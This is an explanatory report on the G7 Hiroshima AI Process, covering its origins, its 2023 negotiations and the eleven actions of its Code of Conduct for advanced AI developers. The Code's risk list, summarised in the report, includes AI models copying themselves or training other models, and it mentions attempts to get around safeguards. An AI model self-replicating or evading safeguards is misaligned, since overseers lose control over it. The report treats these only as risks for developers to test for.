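# The G7 Hiroshima AI Process: What It Committed To and How Governments Have Tried to Put It into Practice

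## The G7, the OECD and generative AI in early 2023

Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, wealthy democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, to work together on advanced artificial intelligence. By the end of that year, their governments had agreed on a policy framework that includes principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris, later built a public system through which companies report how they apply the code.

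The Hiroshima AI Process ("the Process") has no headquarters, no staff of its own and no power to impose penalties. Most of these limits follow from the kind of body the G7 is.

### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, through the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The group began in 1975, when six countries met at Rambouillet in France after the first oil crisis. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977. Russia belonged from 1998 until its invasion of Crimea in 2014. The seven countries made up about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

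The G7 decides by consensus and has neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the G7*. The presidency rotates each year in a fixed order (France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada), and the EU never holds it. The presiding government sets the priorities, hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and pays for all of it. Japan presided in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026; the United States follows in 2027.

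The G7 presidency passes to a different government every January, which is awkward for any project that takes longer than a year. Each government brings its own priorities, and the previous year's initiative survives only if the new presidency wants it or someone outside the group keeps it going.

The G7 mainly produces written statements. Before each summit, the leaders' chief negotiators, known as sherpas, work out the wording of a communiqué, which the leaders then issue. Ministers for digital affairs, health, finance and so on meet separately and publish their own declarations. None of these documents is legally binding, but a government that ignores a communiqué has to explain itself to its partners at the next meeting. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* credits the documents with considerable political impact, because many other countries and international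 organisations look to what the seven decide.

Lawyers call such commitments soft law, meaning written rules or promises that the parties expect each other to keep but that no court can enforce. Hard law means treaties, statutes and regulations. Most international agreements on AI are soft law. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined AI diplomacy up to mid-2025 and argued that companies and experts now sit in on much of it, but that states still decide the agenda, the text and how it is carried out. If that is right, the effect of a G7 text on AI will show in what each member government does with it at home.

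### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD has permanent staff and a regular budget, which the G7 lacks. Its 38 member countries include all seven G7 countries. G7 presidencies invite it to supply evidence, data and expertise, and it has done so on international taxation and climate policy as well as AI. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) describes the standing institutions around the G7 and similar groups as acting together as a sort of secretariat, providing follow-through as presidencies change.

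The G7 and the OECD had been sharing work on AI for years before Hiroshima. In 2016 the G7's technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, and began an international discussion of principles for AI. The OECD started work on AI that year. In 2018 it brought together more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times and outlined a text. Governments adopted the result in May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), commonly called the OECD AI Principles. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the same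 text.

There are five principles, meant for everyone who builds or runs AI systems. In their current wording they come to roughly this:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, which covers inclusive growth, well-being and the environment.
- Those who build and run it should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- They should be open about it. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone whom its output harms should have enough information to challenge that output.
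- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working lives, under foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.
- The organisations responsible should be accountable, which means keeping datasets, processes and decisions traceable and managing risk at every phase.

Five further recommendations are for governments to invest in research, foster the data and computing infrastructure that AI needs, adapt their regulation, prepare workers, and cooperate with each other, including on technical standards.

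An OECD Recommendation is itself soft law. The OECD describes it as a political commitment that adhering countries are expected to do their best to implement.

The Principles also had a more practical limitation: governments had written them before capable chatbots were available to the public. The OECD addressed this only after the G7 met in Hiroshima. In November 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, deliberate misuse, and people's ability to override or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. In spring 2023 the ministers had agreed language on values to start from, but little guidance on how a company should test a large model before releasing it.

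The other relevant body is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. Its full name is clearer than its usual abbreviation, GPAI, which also stands for "general-purpose AI" in discussions of EU law. Canada and France wanted an expert panel for AI modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. According to Brookings, the United States initially declined to join, but did so in 2020 after securing a name that did not recall the climate panel, and it proposed the OECD Principles as the foundation. The Partnership opened that year with fifteen founding members and a secretariat at the OECD.

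The Global Partnership struggled. Many of its experts had expected to advise on policy, but several governments, including that of the United States, wanted only practical tools from them. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so the other members felt that Canada and France were in charge. Contributions to the budget were minimal or voluntary, and staff kept leaving. In July 2024 the OECD (2024) announced that it and the Global Partnership would combine their AI work in one partnership of 44 countries under the Global Partnership's name. The membership has since grown to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. In May 2023, though, the Global Partnership still had its own membership and programme, and the G7 leaders named it and the OECD as separate partners.

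### The spring of ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and they knew of no consumer application that had grown faster (Hu 2023, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Reuters). The figure is approximate because it is based on an outside firm's traffic data. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues 2026) describes the Hiroshima AI Process as a response to this rapid spread of generative models.

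Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns learned from many examples. Most generative AI products are built on a foundation model, a large model that a company trains once on broad data and that the company or its customers then adapt to many jobs. According to the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, the code of conduct that the G7 published later in 2023 applies to "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems".

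Foundation models split responsibility between developers and deployers in a way that older software mostly did not. The developer designs and trains the model. The deployer uses an AI system without having built the model, such as a bank that runs its customer service on a model it rents. The bank knows its customers but knows little about how the model was trained, and the developer cannot foresee everything a bank, a school or a political campaign will do with it, so any set of rules has to decide which of them is responsible for what.

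Nearly every later document uses the term "red-teaming", which means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, so that its makers find the weak points before someone hostile does.

The G7's members differed on how to govern AI. The European Commission had proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and it was still before the European Parliament in the spring of 2023. The United States had no general AI statute and relied on voluntary frameworks and company promises; the White House put a set of those promises in writing in July. Japan, which chaired the G7, preferred guidelines that companies could apply flexibly rather than a new statute with penalties. Some of the pressure for rules came from the industry. On 16 May, three days before the summit opened, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman urged a US Senate panel to impose new ones, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ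 reported.

The G7 was unlikely to adopt a single rulebook, because the EU was preparing an AI law and no equivalent was expected in the United States or Japan. The members could agree on interoperability, which means that countries keep their own rules but make them compatible enough that, for example, a company can reuse a risk assessment it wrote for one government when another asks for the same thing. *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies interoperability between national frameworks as a main theme of the G7's statements that spring.

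### From Takasaki to Hiroshima

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. AI was one of six themes, alongside cross-border data flows, network infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies and digital competition. Slides from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed meeting on internet policy, show that the officials' working group had focused its AI discussions on interoperability.

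The action plan the G7 ministers endorsed seems to have come out of those discussions. Much of it concerns technical standards. A technical standard is a published specification, agreed by experts in a standards body, for making, measuring or managing something. It lets a buyer or regulator compare companies' practices. The ministers resolved to make more people aware of international work on AI standards, help them take part in it and encourage them to adopt the results. They also wanted a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. The plan briefly mentions generative AI as one of the "upcoming opportunities and challenges" on which to cooperate.

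The main declaration devotes one of its 59 paragraphs, the 47th, to generative AI. In it, the ministers of the G7 (2023) recognised a need to take stock of the technology "in the near term" and planned further talks, which could cover governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They suggested that the OECD analyse the impact of policy developments and that the Global Partnership on AI run practical projects. Press coverage, including the South China Morning Post's, presented the meeting as a reaction to ChatGPT. That is fair for paragraph 47, but the rest of the AI agenda would have made sense even if chatbots had not existed.

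Three weeks later, the leaders discussed AI in Hiroshima. According to *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the Japanese Cabinet Office's digest of the summit, they did so on 19 May at a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. They issued their communiqué on 20 May. Paragraph 38 covers topics including the metaverse, quantum technology and the protection of children online, with two sentences on the Hiroshima AI Process near the middle.

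Much of the leaders' wording comes directly from the text the ministers agreed at Takasaki in April, but the leaders wanted to take stock "immediately" rather than in the near term. They also went beyond the ministers' plan for future discussions, telling the responsible ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process as a G7 working group, to run it inclusively and to involve both the OECD and the Global Partnership. The list of topics is almost the same as in April, except that disinformation now comes under foreign information manipulation instead of the reverse.

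The leaders also made a small change to the ministers' wording on standards. In April the ministers had backed standards that come out of "private sector-led multistakeholder processes". In May the leaders dropped the words "private sector-led" and committed to approaches to AI standards that are "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Neither document explains the change, but it would certainly have suited the EU, which was about to have such a framework. The leaders kept the ministers' acknowledgement that policy instruments may vary across G7 members, so nobody had to give up a preferred way of regulating to sign.

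The G7 leaders' mandate was loose. They asked for discussions and listed topics that these "could include", among them copyright and foreign disinformation but not the use of AI to build weapons. They did not ask for a code of conduct or any commitment from companies, and they did not mention testing models before release.

The deadline is also unclear. The English text calls for "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", which could mean that the ministers had to finish by then or only that they had to be talking. The Japanese government's provisional translation applies the date to setting up the Process. The government's summary of the working lunch is firmer, and its version turned out to be the one that mattered. Under that version, ministers were to begin promptly and report their results by the end of the year, which left them a little over seven months.

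## What governments agreed between May and December 2023

The working group started by finding out what worried each government. The OECD sent the G7 members a questionnaire on generative AI and wrote up the answers in July and August. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), published on 7 September, reports the results and briefly describes how the technology had developed. The OECD called the results a snapshot of the first half of 2023. They show which risks governments considered most pressing but do not measure how much harm each one was doing.

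Disinformation ranked first among the risks, followed by copyright, privacy, and the worsening of bias and discrimination, according to Canada's privacy commissioner, who testified to parliament later in the year (openparliament.ca). *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), a Yomiuri Shimbun article published by Asia News Network, also lists false information and the manipulation of public opinion first. The newspaper attributes the questionnaire to the Japanese government, but it was probably the same survey.

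In their summary, the ministers listed productivity gains first among the benefits, followed by innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis, but they did not present the list as an order of importance.

### The September draft

On the day the OECD published its report, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) met by video and agreed to start with a code of conduct for developers, which they called "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They promised to give their leaders a text based on a set of guiding principles. By the end of the year, they planned to add a broader framework, including principles for everyone who builds, deploys or uses advanced AI.

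The ministers also published a first list of ten principles for developers. The final version kept all ten, though the negotiators reworded most of them. The ministers had not decided what to do about copyright and data protection, and agreed only to keep considering both. By early October the draft had an eleventh item on those two subjects.

### The dispute over how binding it should be

The members remained divided on regulation over the summer. In July the EU's industry chief, Thierry Breton, travelled to Tokyo to promote the European approach. According to iTnews Asia's *Japan leaning toward softer AI rules than EU*, a Japanese official close to the deliberations expected Japan's rules to be closer to the American attitude. The official said this was largely because Japan wanted AI to make up for a shrinking workforce and create demand for the advanced chips it planned to manufacture.

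Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the Japanese government's AI strategy council, called the EU's rules "a little too strict". He considered one proposed duty, to disclose the copyrighted material used in training, almost impossible to meet. In the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), he later placed Japan in the middle ground between countries that promote AI and countries that lean toward regulating it. That fairly describes Japan's role as chair, but on binding law Japan was still on the American side. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, a report for a Brussels think tank, found no plans in Japan for statutory rules on generative AI.

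CSIS grouped Canada with the EU as a supporter of comprehensive, binding rules, and put Britain on the other side of the split with Japan and the United States. Canada's government had proposed an AI law in 2022.

G7 members disagreed about whether anyone should check that companies followed the code, though nobody seems to have suggested making it legally binding. *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits* (Deutsch and Nardelli, Bloomberg, 6 October 2023) reported that the United States opposed any oversight, while the EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the code. The United States was also pressing the other members to adopt the voluntary commitments it had agreed with OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and others in July.

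Deutsch and Nardelli relied on unnamed people familiar with private talks, so the account may be incomplete. It does fit the text that the governments eventually published. In the Code of Conduct, as the Hiroshima AI Process website reproduces it, the governments "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools that would help organisations stay accountable. One sentence later they refer to monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". The two phrases sit oddly together, and they look like the work of negotiators who could not agree. The EU did not get its public list of violators, and the United States accepted a promise to return to the subject. (The OECD worked out what monitoring would mean during 2024.)

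On 9 October, G7 officials and ministers met informally in Kyoto during the Internet Governance Forum. They reached a basic agreement on a draft of eleven items, according to Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023). According to a Reuters report carried by Rappler, Věra Jourová, the European Commission's digital chief, told the forum that a code would be a bridge until regulation was in place. The American and Japanese governments did not have to agree that regulation would follow.

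### The leaders' statement of 30 October

On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents, the Guiding Principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems and the Code of Conduct. The Code takes the same eleven points and explains in more detail what developers should do about each. The principles on their own are short, and come to this:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
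2. After release, find and fix vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, deal with incidents and patterns of misuse.
3. Report publicly what a system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it.
4. Share information and report incidents, including to governments, civil society and academics.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
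7. Where technically feasible, give users a way to recognise AI-generated content, such as a watermark.
8. Prioritise research and investment that reduce risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Take appropriate measures over the data that goes in, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

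The negotiators made some of the September wording firmer. Developers were originally to "endeavor to" find and mitigate vulnerabilities after release. The final principle drops "endeavor to" and adds incidents and misuse. The fourth principle now also includes reporting of incidents. The negotiators weakened other wording, adding "where technically feasible" to the principle on watermarks and "where appropriate" to the one on standards. They also removed environmental risks from the eighth principle, although these reappear in the Code's longer text.

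The Code mentions all the fears that members reported in the OECD survey, but in a different order. Its list of risks that developers should consider in testing starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by cyberattacks, and disinformation comes near the end. Malgieri and Kamath trace the principles and the Code to EU and US drafts, which may partly explain why the order differs from the survey's.

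The leaders gave their ministers only two months, until the end of the year, to finish the broader framework and write a work plan for what came next. In that time, the ministers were also to consult governments, companies, academics and civil society, including in developing and emerging economies outside the G7.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day the G7 released its code of conduct, and Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that the G7 governments were still trying to persuade companies to commit to the code and had not released a list of signatories.

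### The Comprehensive Policy Framework

The ministers of the G7 (2023) met online again on 1 December and endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. Most of it already existed. The package has four parts:

- **The risk analysis.** This is the OECD's report on its survey, which the ministers had welcomed in September.
- **The Guiding Principles.** The October list for developers stays in force, and a new version covers all "AI actors", meaning anyone involved in designing, building, deploying, providing or using advanced AI.
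- **The Code of Conduct.** The leaders had welcomed this in October, and it still applies only to organisations that develop advanced AI systems.
- **Project-based cooperation.** Governments and international organisations run joint projects on particular problems.

Only the principles for all actors and the details of the projects were new in December, but the ministers now treated the framework's four parts as one package that they would keep up to date.

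The projects are the part most directly aimed at disinformation, the risk that members had ranked first. The main one was the Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, a scheme to propose and test ideas for countering disinformation. Its organisers included the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO. The ministers also hoped that projects would help evaluate tools for tracing content to its originator and labels that mark content as AI-generated. A new Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership was to support some of this work. The framework also lists two existing partnerships, one between the United States and the EU on AI and another in which the United States, Britain and Canada fund AI for development. It sets no budget or deadline for any of them.

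According to Asia News Network's account of the December meeting, the members reached agreement despite their different positions on regulation because they shared a sense of urgency about false information. Elections were due in 2024 in Taiwan and the United States and for the European Parliament, and fake videos of the war in Gaza were circulating. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had also taken a personal interest, attending a University of Tokyo lecture on generative AI during the summer holidays and appointing an adviser, Hideki Murai, to coordinate the work across Japan's ministries.

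On 6 December, the leaders issued a statement that acknowledged the framework and urged AI actors to support the principles and the Code, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The statement met the year-end deadline.

### From developers to everyone

In September the ministers had planned to write guiding principles for deploying and using advanced AI, which would cover, for example, a bank that rents a model or a school that puts one in a classroom. They later applied the eleven principles for developers to all actors, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth.

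This makes the list harder to use. A bank, for example, can report an incident but cannot secure a model hosted on another company's servers. The ministers noted that only developers can apply some of the elements, and that duties should be proportionate to the system's risk and the actor's role. But they did not sort the principles by role, so each deployer has to work out which of the eleven apply to it. They did specify that people who use open-source advanced AI, which anyone can download and run, are not exempt.

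The twelfth principle is to "promote and contribute to trustworthy and responsible use of advanced AI systems". Under it, AI actors should look for ways to improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy, training and awareness, including on how advanced AI can make disinformation worse. The ministers also encourage them to cooperate and share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

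This principle is the only one written with ordinary users in mind, and it is undemanding. A company that deploys a chatbot could satisfy much of it with a staff training course. The principle does not require the company to test the chatbot for its own customers or give them a way to complain. Deployers also received no code of conduct, so they lack the detailed guidance that developers received.

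### What governments promised and what they asked of companies

Most of the framework is about what other people should do. The governments' own promises are in the work plan of 1 December and a few sentences of the Code. They undertook to:

- develop proposals for monitoring how companies apply the Code, in consultation with the OECD and others;
- review the principles and the Code, and update them as the technology changes, with outside consultation;
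- seek support for both texts from governments outside the G7;
- encourage more organisations to commit to the Code, and list those that do on a new website;
- continue the joint projects, and coordinate their positions at the OECD, the Global Partnership and the United Nations.

For most of these the ministers wrote "we plan to" or "we intend to". The work plan covers Italy's presidency in 2024 but sets no dates within it. No government promised to pass a law or to apply the principles to its own use of AI, although public bodies may endorse the Code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) later recommended adding guidelines for government use and specific ways for people to obtain redress when AI harms them.

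The governments asked companies to do more, and to do it sooner. They called on developers to commit to the Code and follow its eleven actions in proportion to the risks, "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. They also asked companies to set up internal governance, including self-assessment, and to contribute good practices to help governments design the monitoring. Companies should not build or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights.

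Like other G7 texts, the Code carried no penalties, and in December 2023 there was no procedure for checking whether developers followed it. Some organisations had by then issued statements of support, which the ministers welcomed without naming the organisations.

### The clause on different jurisdictions

A sentence near the start of the Code made the agreement possible by letting jurisdictions take "their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". The ministers' September statement had a longer version that listed the options as legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or some combination, but the Code leaves out this list.

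The third principle, for example, calls for public reporting on what a system can and cannot do. The EU could make this a legal duty with fines, Japan could put it in a guideline, and the United States could leave it as a promise by companies. The G7 would treat all three as implementing the same action.

This let the governments move quickly, from a two-sentence mandate to a code that every member accepted in a little over five months. A stricter text would probably have failed or taken much longer, because the AI Act was still under negotiation and the Biden administration could do little to regulate companies without Congress. With the clause, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement* (2023) could describe the voluntary Code as a complement to the forthcoming binding law, and Japan and the United States could sign the same document without accepting that they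 needed such a law.

The members agreed on a list of good practices but not on what counts as carrying them out. The Code has no minimum that every government must put into effect. Writing for company compliance departments, Schildkraut and Millar (2024) examined the different approaches behind the Code in *The Illusion of International Consensus*. The title suggests that a lawyer advising a global company cannot treat the G7's agreement as a single set of rules. Malgieri and Kamath worried more generally that governments sign "lofty declarations" on AI and then fail to follow through.

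Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more optimistic. They compared the Code with AI regulation in the G7 countries and found the two highly interoperable. This counts in the Code's favour, since rules that contradicted it would have made it useless. But rules are more easily compatible in their principles than in their detailed requirements. Two governments can both want developers to test for risks and still disagree about which tests are good enough or who should run them.

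Malgieri and Kamath proposed "AI adequacy" to give companies more legal certainty. The term recalls EU data-protection law, under which the European Commission can decide that another country's rules protect personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. The G7 adopted no such arrangement for AI. A developer could follow the Code in full and carefully document its risk assessment, and a regulator in another member country could still ask for a different one.

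## The eleven actions of the Code of Conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long. It opens with a preamble and then sets out eleven actions, each under the matching Guiding Principle.

According to the preamble, universities, charities and companies can all endorse the Code. They should carry out the actions in a way that is "commensurate to the risks", with more effort for systems that could do more harm. The list is non-exhaustive, so a developer may need to do more than the eleven actions.

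### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Under Action 1, the longest, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life so that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks". They should combine testing methods, such as red-teaming, and use both their own staff and independent outsiders as testers. Tests should take place in secure environments and at several points, particularly before release. Developers should also try to keep their datasets, processes and decisions traceable, and support all this with regularly updated technical documentation.

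When they design the tests, developers should consider seven kinds of risk:

- **Weapons.** A system could make it easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for groups that are not states.
- **Cyberattack.** A system could help someone find and exploit weaknesses in software. The drafters note that the same abilities can be useful for defence and may belong in a system.
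- **Health and safety.** This includes what happens when a system uses tools, controls physical equipment or interferes with critical infrastructure.
- **Self-replication.** Models could make copies of themselves or train other models.
- **Harm to individuals, communities and society.** The examples are bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law.
- **Threats to democratic values and human rights.** Disinformation comes under this heading.
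- **Chain reactions.** A single event could set off others and do considerable damage to an entire city, field of activity or community.

The last item is the oddest, and the Code contains no example of it. A fault that spread from one bank's AI system to the rest of the financial system would probably qualify.

The list is broad, but *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025), a review of how international AI documents deal with gender, found that neither the Guiding Principles nor the Code mentions it explicitly. A developer can test for discrimination against women as a form of harmful bias, but it has to think of doing so itself.

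Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to consider making it easier for users and other outsiders to report problems, for example by paying bounties for responsibly disclosed weaknesses. It also encourages them to document reported incidents.

### Reports, information sharing and internal policies

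Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The companies usually call this a system card or model card. It should cover, for example:

- the tests that the developer ran for risks to safety, security, society and human rights;
- what the system can do, and any serious limitations that affect how people should use it;
- the system's effects on safety and society, such as bias or loss of privacy;
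- the results of red-teaming.

Deployers and users should be able to understand the report well enough to interpret the system's output and use it properly. This is the easiest action for an outsider to check, at least as to whether a report exists. Judging whether the report is good enough is harder, because the Code's standard is "meaningful information" and the four items above are only examples.

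*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the researchers' own list of 100 things a developer could disclose about a foundation model, and counted how many of them each of six government policies required. As of February 2024, the G7 Code required 12 and the EU AI Act, which had been agreed but was not yet in force, required 30. The Code required slightly more than two other voluntary texts, Canada's code (nine) and the pledges companies made to the White House in July 2023 (seven).

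Of the Code's 12 requirements, seven were about the model itself and five about its distribution and use. None was about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, whereas the AI Act had nine requirements about these inputs.

These figures are from early 2024 and depend on the researchers' list. Canada's code, for example, asked developers to keep a database of incidents, but this did not count toward its score because it was not among the 100 items. The count is also a poor measure of how precise the policies are. Bommasani and colleagues complained that none of the six policies specified how exact a developer's figures had to be or how to report test results.

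Under Action 4, developers should share information with other developers, governments, civil society and academics. The information covers evaluation reports, safety and security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should also set up or join a forum for developing common standards and good practices. The heading mentions reporting incidents, but the text underneath does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

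Timing matters most for dangerous capabilities. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) compared the voluntary frameworks for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and found that none, including the Code, required developers to share information about such capabilities before deployment. A developer could therefore comply with the Code even if a government learned that its model helps people make weapons only on the day of its public release or later.

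Under Action 5, organisations should adopt, disclose and regularly update policies for governance and risk management, and train staff to follow them. They should also disclose their privacy policies where appropriate, including how they handle users' prompts and the system's outputs.

### Security and the labelling of AI-generated content

Action 6 is about security, and most of its detail concerns model weights. These are the numbers that a model learns during training, and they largely determine what it can do. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers and try to remove its safeguards. Developers should therefore keep the weights in a secure environment and limit access to them. They should also have a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who plans to leak the weights, and this programme should match the protection they give their most valuable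 trade secrets. The action also covers servers, datasets, algorithms and regular security reviews.

Action 7 aims to help people recognise AI-generated content. Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks or other provenance data, meaning information about where content came from. The data should identify the service or model, but it need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether one of their systems produced a particular image or text. The G7 separately encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are interacting with an AI system.

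The words "where technically feasible" had some justification. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that Google and two American universities organised in October 2023, the month the G7 published the Code. One of the workshop's main questions was how far anyone could detect AI-generated content. But the Code lets each developer decide what is feasible, and a developer that finds watermarks expensive or unpopular has a motive to judge them infeasible.

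### Research, global challenges, standards and data

The other four actions are more general. Under Action 8, developers should prioritize research that reduces risks and invest in tools for doing so. Suggested subjects include human rights, the protection of children, privacy, intellectual property, bias and disinformation. Developers should also manage the environmental and climate impacts of their systems.

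Action 9 repeats the principle on climate, health and education, and adds that developers should support programmes that teach the public about AI. This action would be difficult to fail, since almost any large developer can point to a medical or educational project.

Action 10, on international technical standards, names some subjects for them, including testing methods, watermarks, cybersecurity policies and public reporting.

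In Action 11, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, and to adopt safeguards that respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyright. Suitable measures "could include" transparency, training techniques that protect personal data, and tests to check that a system does not reveal confidential information.

Action 11 is a weak result, given that the G7's members had ranked copyright and privacy among their main worries in summer 2023. The Code does not require developers to disclose what they trained a model on, and it takes no position on whether they may train on copyrighted works without permission. The only firmer sentence in Action 11 is that organisations should comply with the law, which they already have to do.

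### "Commit", "should" and "encouraged"

The Code's wording varies in strength. In the eleven actions, organisations "commit" to something four times and are "encouraged" to do something eight times. The most common word is "should", which appears nearly 30 times. "Must" appears once in the whole document, in the preamble, where it applies to states' obligations under human rights law.

The Code mostly uses "commit" for duties that are hard to fail. Two of the four commitments are in Action 1, where organisations commit to "devote attention" to the seven risks and to work with others on reducing them. The other two are in Action 8 and concern research and investment in mitigation tools. None of the four specifies an amount, a date or a required result. By contrast, developers "should" publish a transparency report and secure model weights, both of which an inspector could check. They are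 "encouraged" to offer bounties, keep incident records, label chatbots and adopt copyright safeguards.

The drafters also qualified many of the duties. "As appropriate" appears seven times in the actions and "where appropriate" another seven, along with variants such as "where feasible". Some of these qualifiers do little harm, since it makes sense for developers to adopt a technical standard only where it suits their system. Others are more awkward. Developers should share safety information with public authorities "as appropriate", which lets a company that discovers an alarming capability decide for itself whether to tell the government.

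Some passages have no such verb. Independent external testing, perhaps the most demanding practice in the document, appears in a sentence that begins "This includes employing", so it is unclear whether the testing is a duty or an example.

The word "commit" is strange in voluntary guidance, because a developer that has never endorsed the Code has not committed to anything. The drafters probably took it from an earlier document that companies had already agreed to.

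### What came from the White House pledges

That document is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. Its introduction promised that the United States would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

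Inflection AI, one of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments, welcomed the Code when the G7 published it. Its statement, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, describes the Code as building on those commitments and extending them beyond the United States.

Much of the wording is the same, so the changes are easy to see.

| Subject | White House pledges, July 2023 | G7 Code, October 2023 |
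|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | For pledges about particular models, only those more powerful than any then released | "The most advanced AI systems", with no cut-off |
| Testing | Companies commit to internal and external red-teaming for major releases | Internal and independent external testing, in proportion to the risks |
| Bounties | Companies commit to offer them, or to add AI to existing schemes | The G7 encourages developers to consider them |
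| Public reports | Companies commit to publish one for each significant new model | Developers should publish one for each significant release, covering human rights as well |
| Model weights | Secure storage, limited access and detection of insider threats | Nearly the same wording, plus regular security reviews |
| AI-generated content | Watermarks or provenance data for sound and images | All types of content, where technically feasible |
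| Governance policies | No separate pledge | Action 5 |
| Training data and copyright | No separate pledge | Action 11 |

Five of the seven risks in Action 1 also come from the White House list. The G7 added nuclear weapons to the risk from chemical, biological and radiological weapons, critical infrastructure to the risk from control of physical systems, and the training of other models to the risk of self-replication. The other two, the risks to democracy and the risk of chain reactions, are new.

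Overall, the Code is broader than the pledges but less firm. The clearest example is bounties, which the companies had "commit[ted] to establishing". Three months later, the G7 only encouraged developers to consider them. The Code may be less firm because it was meant for any organisation in any country, while the pledges covered seven American companies that had already agreed to them. The pledges also had some loopholes. For example, companies had to disclose their tests for dangerous capabilities only so far as it was "responsible" to do so.

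The bigger difference is that the White House could name the companies that had made its pledges.

### What the Code leaves out

**Definitions.** The Code does not explain when a risk is "unreasonable" and has no test for which systems count as "advanced". By contrast, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied its reporting duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the G7 probably avoided a rigid definition so that the Code could adapt as the technology changed. They still want a glossary of agreed terms, and they point out that the governments never settled which criteria, such as computing power or dataset size, should determine whether a system is advanced.

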